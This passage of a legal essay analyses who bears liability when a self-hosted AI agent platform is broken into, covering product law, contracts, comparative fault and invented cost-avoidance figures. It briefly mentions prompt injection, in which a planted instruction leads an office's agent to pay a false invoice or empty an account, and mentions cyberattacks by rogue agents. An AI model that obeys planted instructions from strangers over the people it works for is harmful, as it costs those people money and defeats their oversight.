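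Appeal judges will need time to settle the question, partly because companies are settling cases before trial. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial* that TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap all reached confidential settlements with two teenagers whose trial was due to open in Los Angeles in November. OpenAI is still fighting three lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing among other things that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

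The Restatement's rules apply to businesses that sell or distribute products. They probably cover a company that gives a platform away to promote its paid services, but they do not cover a volunteer who publishes code as a hobby.

### When the only loss is money

A claimant who wins on the product question may still be blocked by the economic loss rule, which keeps most purely financial losses out of tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes product liability). The leading case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Turbines on several supertankers broke down and damaged only themselves, and the US Supreme Court held that the ships' charterers had to rely on their contracts. The Court was applying maritime law, but most states follow some version of the rule. The rule does not stop claims for injury to people or damage to other property.

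If a stranger ruins a translator's computer, the translator can claim for the computer. A claim for deleted photographs is less certain, because judges disagree about whether data is property for this purpose. Money paid to a fraudster and the cost of investigating a leak are purely financial losses.

Some states make an exception and allow claims for financial losses when the duty to take care doesn't come from a contract. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole personal data about some 62,000 employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group and used it to file false tax returns. The employees said the group had failed to encrypt the data or use adequate firewalls and login checks. Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer that collects such data and stores it on an internet-connected computer must take reasonable care to protect it, and that the employees could claim for their financial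 losses. In the same year, a federal appeals court applying Illinois and Missouri law rejected claims by banks that had lost money after thieves stole card data from a supermarket chain. Even in Pennsylvania, *Dittman* mainly helps people sue the operator that held their data, such as the office manager's firm. It doesn't decide whether they can sue the company that wrote the operator's software.

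### The criminal in the middle

A builder will also argue that a criminal caused the harm. Under section 449 of an older Restatement, from 1965, a third person's act doesn't excuse negligent conduct if the likelihood of that act is one of the dangers that make the conduct negligent, even if the act is a crime. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's door unlocked isn't excused because a burglar committed the theft.

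The result often depends on how foreseeable the crime was. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court refused to hold fertiliser manufacturers liable for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, although the claimant said they could have made the fertiliser less explosive. The bombers had mixed it with other ingredients to make something the manufacturers never sold. In 2003, a federal judge in New York let victims of the September 11 attacks sue Boeing over its cockpit doors, because the doors were meant partly to keep intruders out.

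A platform's login, like the cockpit door, is meant to keep strangers out. If the builder ships the platform with the login switched off, a stranger who gets in is using it as it was built. After years of attacks on open databases, and then on Langflow itself, a builder can hardly call such a break-in unforeseeable. OpenAI argues in the Florida cases that a chatbot's supplier isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. That argument would not help the builder of an agent platform, because the attacker takes over the victim's own software.

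Prompt injection is also foreseeable, but the claim fails for lack of a reasonable alternative if no available design would have stopped the planted instruction. The claimant would have to propose a practical design, such as a login with narrower permissions or an approval step before payments.

### When the user changed the product

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to speed up work, and the machine crushed an employee's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't responsible for a substantial alteration that made a safe product dangerous. The same court ruled differently in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a case about a forklift truck, because there was evidence that the manufacturer had made the overhead guard removable so that people could use the truck without it.

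An operator who leaves an unsafe default in place has not altered the platform. An operator who rewrites the code to remove a login is in the position of Robinson's employer. Turning the shell back on with a setting the builder supplied is closer to *Lopez*. That doesn't make the builder liable, since many users have good reasons to want a shell, but it lets a jury decide whether the setting was reasonable. A setting that applies to the whole server would be the hardest to defend, as under the EU directive.

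A manufacturer may have a duty to warn about the danger of altering its product, even when the alteration defeats a claim about the product's design. New York's highest court held this in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a teenager lost part of his arm in a meat grinder whose guard his employer had removed. A platform builder that knows many operators turn off a protection should therefore explain the danger next to the setting that turns it off.

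### What the contract takes away

Software licences commonly disclaim all liability or cap it at what the customer paid. Under section 18 of the newer Restatement, such terms don't defeat a product claim for injury to a person, but courts usually enforce them against a business that has only lost money. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug in a program led a construction company to submit a bid that was $1.95 million too low. Washington State's highest court upheld a licence term that came with the software and limited the company's remedy, although the company said it had never agreed to the term.

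The office manager's firm is probably bound in the same way by terms that someone clicked through. The firm's customers didn't agree to those terms, so the cap doesn't bind them, but they still face the economic loss rule.

### What Delta's lawsuit shows about gross negligence

In many states, a contract can't fully protect a company from liability for its own gross negligence, which means taking little or no care. The largest current test is Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update disabled more than eight million Windows computers on 19 July 2024. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and puts its losses at over $500 million. It sued in Georgia for product defect, breach of contract, gross negligence and computer trespass (using a computer without permission), among other claims (Delta Air Lines, 2024).

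In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike continue. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta accused CrowdStrike of sending the update to all its customers at once with hardly any testing. The judge found this enough to support a claim of gross negligence, and noted that CrowdStrike's own president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". She was deciding only whether the claim could go forward. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* notes that a Georgia judge can dismiss a case at that stage only if it is certain that no claim could succeed.

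The trespass claim also survived, because Delta said it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. Builders of agent platforms have good reasons to install security fixes automatically, but they should get permission in advance and respect a customer's refusal.

Other parts of the ruling favoured CrowdStrike. Ellerbe rejected Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule, and observed that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it. Delta had already withdrawn its product claim, so the court will not decide in this case whether such software is a product. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any payment to single-digit millions. The parties were still gathering evidence in spring 2026, according to CrowdStrike's quarterly report for the period to 30 April.

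A twelve-person firm isn't a sophisticated party in Ellerbe's sense, and it had no chance to negotiate. But the firm would still have to show that the platform builder was extremely careless. An open login would be fairly good evidence if the builder kept it after learning that strangers were using it to take over customers' servers. Published warnings would help the builder because they show some care, but they also prove that it knew of the risk.

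People who had no contract with the vendor have done no better so far. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence and lost in June 2025. Their appeal was still pending in March 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. But they lost for a reason specific to aviation. CrowdStrike quotes the ruling that a federal airline deregulation law blocks state claims related to airline services, even when the defendant is not an airline.

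### What lawmakers have changed

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* leaves other defences open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the ban as narrow but targeted.

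If the office manager's agent obeys a stranger and empties an account, the platform builder can't argue that the model made its own decision. It can still argue that the manager switched off the approval step. The law also bars the firm from blaming the model's decision, because the firm used the AI. The law doesn't create new liability, so a claimant still has to prove a defect or carelessness.

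The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do more. As introduced, it would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers for unsafe design or missing warnings. It would also remove several of the obstacles a small firm faces, because it counts financial injury as harm and restricts contract terms that waive users' rights. A business that deploys an AI system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, but it is unclear whether building an agent on a canvas would count as substantial modification. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have since called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, partly because of cyberattacks by rogue agents.

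Other politicians in Washington want to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An act of Congress or a court ruling can cancel a state statute, but a presidential order can't. Goldman noted in 2025 that the effect of a moratorium on lawsuits like *Garcia* would depend on its wording. AB 316 is an obvious target because it singles out AI. Ordinary product law is more likely to survive because it applies equally to other products.

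### Should software makers be liable at all?

Lawyers disagree about what the general rule on insecure software should be. In *Who's Afraid of Products Liability?* (2023), Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky argue for a defect standard, under which judges would ask whether the software itself was as safe as it should have been. A flaw wouldn't automatically count as a defect, which addresses critics' objection that all complex software has flaws. Judges already make that distinction for cars, which can be dangerous without being defective.

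A second group prefers a safe harbour, which would protect companies that followed good development practices even if a flaw got through. Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky (*Shields Up for Software*, 2023) would combine this with automatic liability for a short list of the worst practices. Jim Dempsey (*Standards for Software Liability*, 2024) also wants a minimum standard that prohibits particular dangerous features, along with a defect test for other flaws and a safe harbour for companies with a sound development process.

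A safe harbour gives companies a reason to invest in security and lets them predict their costs. But it may reward paperwork. A builder could document its testing thoroughly and still ship a platform with the login turned off because it thought users would find a password annoying. A good process doesn't excuse that decision, since the builder knew what the software would do. For defaults, a list of forbidden practices would work better than a review of the development process and be cheaper to enforce.

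Since 2018, a related safe harbour in Ohio has given businesses a defence to some data-breach lawsuits if they followed a recognised security framework. It mainly protects organisations that hold data, so it would help the office manager's firm if the firm could afford to comply.

The third position is that liability would do more harm than good, especially to small firms and open-source projects. A large company can buy insurance and hire lawyers, while a start-up might close after one lawsuit and volunteers might stop publishing code. In its 2023 cyber security strategy, the Biden administration called for legislation on software liability, but tried to meet this objection by saying that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer of a component that a company builds into its product. Sceptics of such lawsuits don't necessarily sympathise with the defendants. Techdirt's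 *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but still cautions those who welcomed the verdicts. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), wants legislators to write a duty of care for chatbot companies into law because it doesn't trust voluntary commitments.

As with the Cyber Resilience Act, this objection is weaker against a duty to require a login than against costlier duties. Exempting volunteers from liability would still make sense, because strict liability could ruin them over a hobby. A company that distributes the same code to attract paying customers has less claim to an exemption.

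## How should responsibility be divided when several parties were careless?

Liability under European and American product law depends mainly on whether one company's product was defective. But most break-ins involve mistakes by several parties, and each can point to someone else's.

Suppose the office manager installs a self-hosted agent platform on a server the firm rents from a hosting company. The platform comes as a ready-made image with the login switched off. The manager copies an invoice template published online and, as its instructions recommend, connects the bookkeeping system with an administrator's password. A month later, an intruder finds the open canvas, steals the stored password and changes a supplier's bank details. The firm's next payment to that supplier, $40,000, goes to the intruder.

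| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Platform builder | Operators put the image on public servers, and intruders look for it there | Made the server refuse to start without a password |
| Office manager (maker) | The password opened the whole bookkeeping system | Asked for a login that can only post drafts |
| The firm (employer and operator) | An employee with no security training was connecting its accounts to new software | Paid somebody to check the set-up; phoned the supplier about the new bank details |
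| Hosting company | The server accepted connections from anywhere | Kept it closed until the customer opened it, or sent a warning |
| Template author | Beginners would follow the instructions | Recommended a restricted login |
| Model supplier | Almost nothing, because the intruder didn't need the model | Almost nothing |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no legal regime yet divides responsibility along such a chain, and that no court has ruled on an agent's act as such. People usually hold the operator of a simple tool, such as a car or refrigerator, responsible, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that with autonomous agents, responsibility may become so diffuse that it has little effect.

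### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

One well-known approach is to look for the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, argue that economic efficiency favours putting the cost of accidents on that party, which gives it a reason to prevent them and keeps the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible. The law's choice would matter less if bargaining cost nothing, because everybody else could pay the least-cost avoider to act, but thousands of operators who have never met can't arrange that.

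The following numbers are invented. A builder has 5,000 operators with servers on the internet. A server without a login has a 2% chance of being taken over each year, and a takeover costs $5,000 on average, so leaving a server open costs an average of $100 a year. An operator needs an hour, worth $60, to learn about the problem and fix it. The builder can instead spend $20,000 to make a login compulsory, after which each operator spends a minute, worth $1, setting a password.

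If the builder acts, the total cost is $25,000. If the builder leaves the job to operators and 40% of them never do it, 3,000 operators spend $180,000 on the fix and the other 2,000 lose $200,000 to intruders, for a total of $380,000, about 15 times as much. Even if every operator did the work, it would cost $300,000, because 5,000 people would repeat the same job. If the compulsory login stopped only half of the takeovers, the total cost with the builder acting would be $275,000, which is still cheaper.

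But the operators who did nothing were careless too. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia article on liability rules, explain the American judge Learned Hand's test, under which people are negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost them less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The fix would have cost each operator $60 and prevented $100 of expected harm. By the same test the builder was far more careless, since it could have prevented $500,000 of expected harm for $25,000.

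Other assumptions can make it cheaper for operators to act:

| Change to the example | Cost if the builder acts | Cost if operators act | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | $380,000 | Builder |
| Only 5% of operators never do the work | $25,000 | $310,000 | Builder |
| The platform has only 200 operators | $20,200 | $15,200 | Operators |
| All operators are experts, who need five minutes; 1% never do it; a compulsory login breaks 500 automated set-ups, at an hour each | $55,000 | $29,750 | Operators |
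| The precaution is a restricted bookkeeping login, which takes an operator ten minutes; the builder would need $2 million to support every bookkeeping system | $2 million | $230,000 | Operators |

In the bookkeeping example, operators are the cheaper choice even though 40% of them do nothing. The builder could reduce that share by spending $20,000 on a screen that asks for a restricted login whenever somebody connects an account. If the share fell to 20%, the total cost would be $160,000, so it's cheapest if both act. Schäfer and Schönenberger treat the least-cost avoider as a good guide for accidents that one party can prevent alone, which they distinguish from accidents in which both need to take care.

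Responsibility for the $40,000 payment may also differ from responsibility for the break-in. A five-minute phone call to the supplier about its new bank details would catch both this fraud and ordinary invoice fraud, which no login prevents. So even if the builder is the least-cost avoider of the takeover, the firm may be the least-cost avoider of the payment, which was the takeover's most expensive result.

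Real numbers are much harder to get. Nobody knows, for instance, how many Langflow operators had left automatic login on. Rizzo, in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, argues that identifying the cheaper cost avoider is one of several elusive problems that make efficiency an impossible goal for the law, and prefers strict liability because it doesn't require courts to solve them. A rough estimate is enough when one solution costs 15 times as much as the other, but Rizzo's objection is serious for settings like shell access, where the costs are closer.

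If nobody knows who the least-cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed suggest putting the cost on whoever can most easily correct the mistake by paying someone else to act. That will usually be the builder, which already deals with every customer and can change its software, prices or terms for all of them at once.

They also accept that a society may care about who ends up richer or poorer, as well as about efficiency. A $40,000 loss could close a twelve-person firm, but spread over 5,000 customers it would be $8 each. In a 1944 case about an exploding bottle, the Californian judge Roger Traynor made this argument for strict liability, writing that the risk "can be insured by the manufacturer and distributed among the public". *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) suggests that the same reasoning applies to most companies that train or deploy AI.

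### Objections to putting the cost on builders

Builders can reply that the operator chose to install the software and put it on the internet. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that users who agree to a provider's terms take over responsibility for safe use, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs. This argument is strong against a platform engineer who read the warning and opened the server anyway, and CrowdSec thought many people running Langflow were engineers of this kind.

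This argument is weaker against the office manager, who didn't know there was a choice. *Acting with AI* (2026) adds that asking for permission once, at set-up, does little after an agent has been acting on its own for some time, and proposes that developers build in checks at foreseeable high-risk moments. The firm's customers and suppliers, who may also lose money, never agreed to anything.

Safe settings also make software less useful, and most of the users affected would never have been attacked. Complicated protections can cause mistakes too. Eykholt and colleagues studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through messaging apps. Its lists of permitted users and tools apply at several levels, with complex rules about which list takes priority, and the researchers warn that users may weaken protections or write rules that don't do what they meant. These are good reasons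 to keep safe settings simple and to take lost work into account, as the expert operators in the table show, but they hardly apply to requiring a password on a public server.

A volunteer who gives software away seems to owe its users very little, and certainly not years of updates and support. But someone who gives away a heater with a known fault should mention it. Similarly, a volunteer who gives away an agent platform should include a password or a warning that nobody can miss.

 

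Strict duties may favour large vendors, because they can spread a fixed cost over more customers. Schäfer and Schönenberger report that American manufacturers paid extremely high premiums for product liability insurance and that many left the market. In the invented example, a compulsory login isn't worth its $20,000 cost to a platform with 200 operators. But most of that cost comes from changing a product people already use. If a login costs $2,000 in a new product's first version, it pays for itself with about 27 operators, so even a small builder can meet that duty.

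The last worry is that protected users become complacent. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that if an injurer always pays in full, the victim has no financial reason to take care. Legislators can deal with this by reducing compensation for careless victims, as most liability rules do. A safe default could also mislead an operator who sees a login page into assuming that the whole platform is safe and connecting an administrator's password. In the invented example, this complacency would have to cost each operator another $71 a year to cancel out the benefit of the login.

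### The firm usually answers to outsiders first

Someone harmed by a firm's agent will normally complain to the firm, and the firm can't redirect the complaint to the software. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known example. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

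Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

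Business Law Today notes that the decision didn't come from a court, but calls the case a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Nobody had hijacked the chatbot, and its supplier was not a party to the case. The decision therefore supports a customer's claim against the office manager's firm, but doesn't help the firm recover from the platform builder.

### How courts, contracts and insurers split the loss

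Under comparative fault, which most American states use in some form, jurors give each party a percentage of the blame. If they gave the builder 60% of the $40,000 loss, the firm 30% and the template's author 10%, the builder would pay $24,000, the author would pay $4,000, and the firm would bear the remaining $12,000. If nobody can find the author, state law decides whether the firm or the builder bears that $4,000. In many states, a claimant with more than half the blame gets nothing. But American courts usually leave purely financial losses to the contract, so these percentages matter most in claims for injury or damaged property.

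Responsibility is harder to divide when some of the fault is assigned to the AI itself. In one of the scenarios in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, which involved a leaked manuscript, three mock jurors assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. An AI system can't pay, so its 15% has to go to somebody else. If the deployer takes all of it, its share rises to 55%. Any part that goes to the victim reduces the victim's compensation, even though the victim is no more at fault than before.

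Responsibility between a firm and its platform builder usually depends first on their contract, which the builder wrote. Under Microsoft's Product Terms as of August 2026, the customer is "responsible for the design, development and use" of any agent it creates with Microsoft's AI services. Templates from other companies come under separate terms. According to its *Summary of Changes* (2026), Microsoft clarified its wording on AI output and third-party examples on 15 November.

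Microsoft's terms are stricter for uses in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, or cause physical damage. The customer must then cover Microsoft's costs from any resulting claims, including claims that Microsoft was itself negligent, and no liability cap applies. These terms could apply to an agent that controls a clinic's equipment, but not to an invoice agent.

n8n's AI terms of March 2026 promise that its AI features will work largely as documented, and otherwise provide them "as is". This gives customers some protection against bugs. It gives them none against an insecure default that the documentation describes, because the software then works exactly as promised. n8n's *Customer Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also requires customers to keep "reasonable access controls over credentials and secrets", whether they use the hosted service or run their own copy.

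In other respects, n8n treats hosted customers and self-hosters differently. It encrypts stored data for hosted customers but tells self-hosters that they must arrange this themselves. According to n8n's *Privacy*, the company is neither controller nor processor of the data in self-hosted workflows, so the duties under European data protection law fall on the operator.

Cloud companies often describe such divisions as "shared responsibility". Microsoft's version for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it. Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application in ready-made services such as Copilot, including its safety systems, while a customer who builds an agent takes on more responsibility.

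This makes sense for a company with security staff, but a provider can also turn a security control into an option for the customer to configure. Taken literally, the model then makes the customer responsible for the setting, whatever default the provider shipped. Eykholt and colleagues argue that AI developers often leave security to end users who can't fully assess the risks. They want researchers to supply ready-made protections, such as sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call, so that safety doesn't depend on expertise.

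Insurance can spread a loss that would ruin one firm. Depending on its wording, a policy may cover the cost of investigating a break-in or money lost to fraud. Insurers usually leave part of the loss with the policyholder, which gives the policyholder a reason to stay careful, as Schäfer and Schönenberger explain. Many also ask applicants about protections such as multi-factor login. The office manager may not know whether these are in place, and a firm can lose its cover if it answers wrongly.

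An insurer that covers thousands of firms could also put more pressure on builders than those firms could separately, by charging more to cover platforms with insecure defaults or by recovering its payouts from the builder, but it would need data to do this. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that liability, insurance and contracts all need a number that a vendor can state at the time of sale, and that nobody measures how many known flaws vendors fix before release.

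### How the answer changes with the facts

The same $40,000 loss could follow from four different causes, and the division of responsibility looks different in each:

| Cause | Platform builder | Firm and maker | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe default kept | Largest share | Smaller share, larger for experts who saw a clear warning | Hosting company, if it offered the image ready-made |
| Safe default knowingly loosened | Small share, unless the switch was too broad or badly explained | Largest share | Template author, if the instructions recommended it |
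| Unknown bug | Little blame at first, more once somebody reports it | None at first, more once a fix is available | Whoever wrote the faulty component |
| Prompt injection with every default safe | Small share | Depends on what the agent could do without supervision | Model supplier, to a small extent |

A builder that knowingly keeps an unsafe default should bear a large share of the responsibility, because it could have changed the setting for everybody. Its share should be larger on a hosted service, where it can see which customers are exposed and correct their settings. The customer's share depends on what it could reasonably have understood. A security company that ignores a prominent warning deserves more blame than an office manager would, even if both lose the same amount.

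**Safe default knowingly loosened.** *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer can sometimes escape liability when a user deliberately gets around a robust safety design. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would likewise hold account holders responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings. But a manager who pasted a line from a template may not have known what it turned on. In that case, the template's author, who did know, deserves part of the blame, and so does the builder if it offered no narrower option.

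**Unknown bug.** When an intruder uses a flaw that nobody had found, perhaps nobody was careless. Strict liability would still make the builder pay for the kinds of harm it covers, and the least-cost argument supports this, since only the builder could have found and fixed the flaw before release. Once a researcher reports the flaw, the builder is responsible for any delay in fixing it, and once a fix is available, an operator who doesn't install it is also responsible. On a hosted service, the builder installs the fix, so the customer doesn't take on that responsibility. *After Cheap Discovery* argues that finding flaws has become cheap and will become cheaper. If so, a builder will find it harder to excuse a flaw that an inexpensive scan would have caught.

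Prompt injection can succeed even when every default is safe, as with the false invoice that the office manager paid. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls defences that rely on prompts alone brittle and recommends adding other layers of protection, which the builder had already supplied. The model supplier could help every platform at once by making its model harder to fool, but it doesn't know what each agent is allowed to do. Its duties under the EU's AI Act don't fill this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the most demanding rules against misuse apply to suppliers of the most powerful models, and these rules include protecting the models themselves from theft.

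That leaves the firm, which decided what the agent could do and who would check its work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that negligence is hard to apply to users of AI agents because they can't always foresee what an agent will do, but this may change as the dangers become better known. The office manager, who approved the payment, is the easiest person to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a reviewer in this position when no record shows what the reviewer could see. If the manager saw only a tidy draft with a plausible amount, the firm should ask why its process relied on one tired person on a Friday. If the firm had also checked the account number and the intruder had faked the supplier's confirmation, perhaps nobody would have been careless, and the firm would bear the loss unless its insurance covered this kind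 of fraud.
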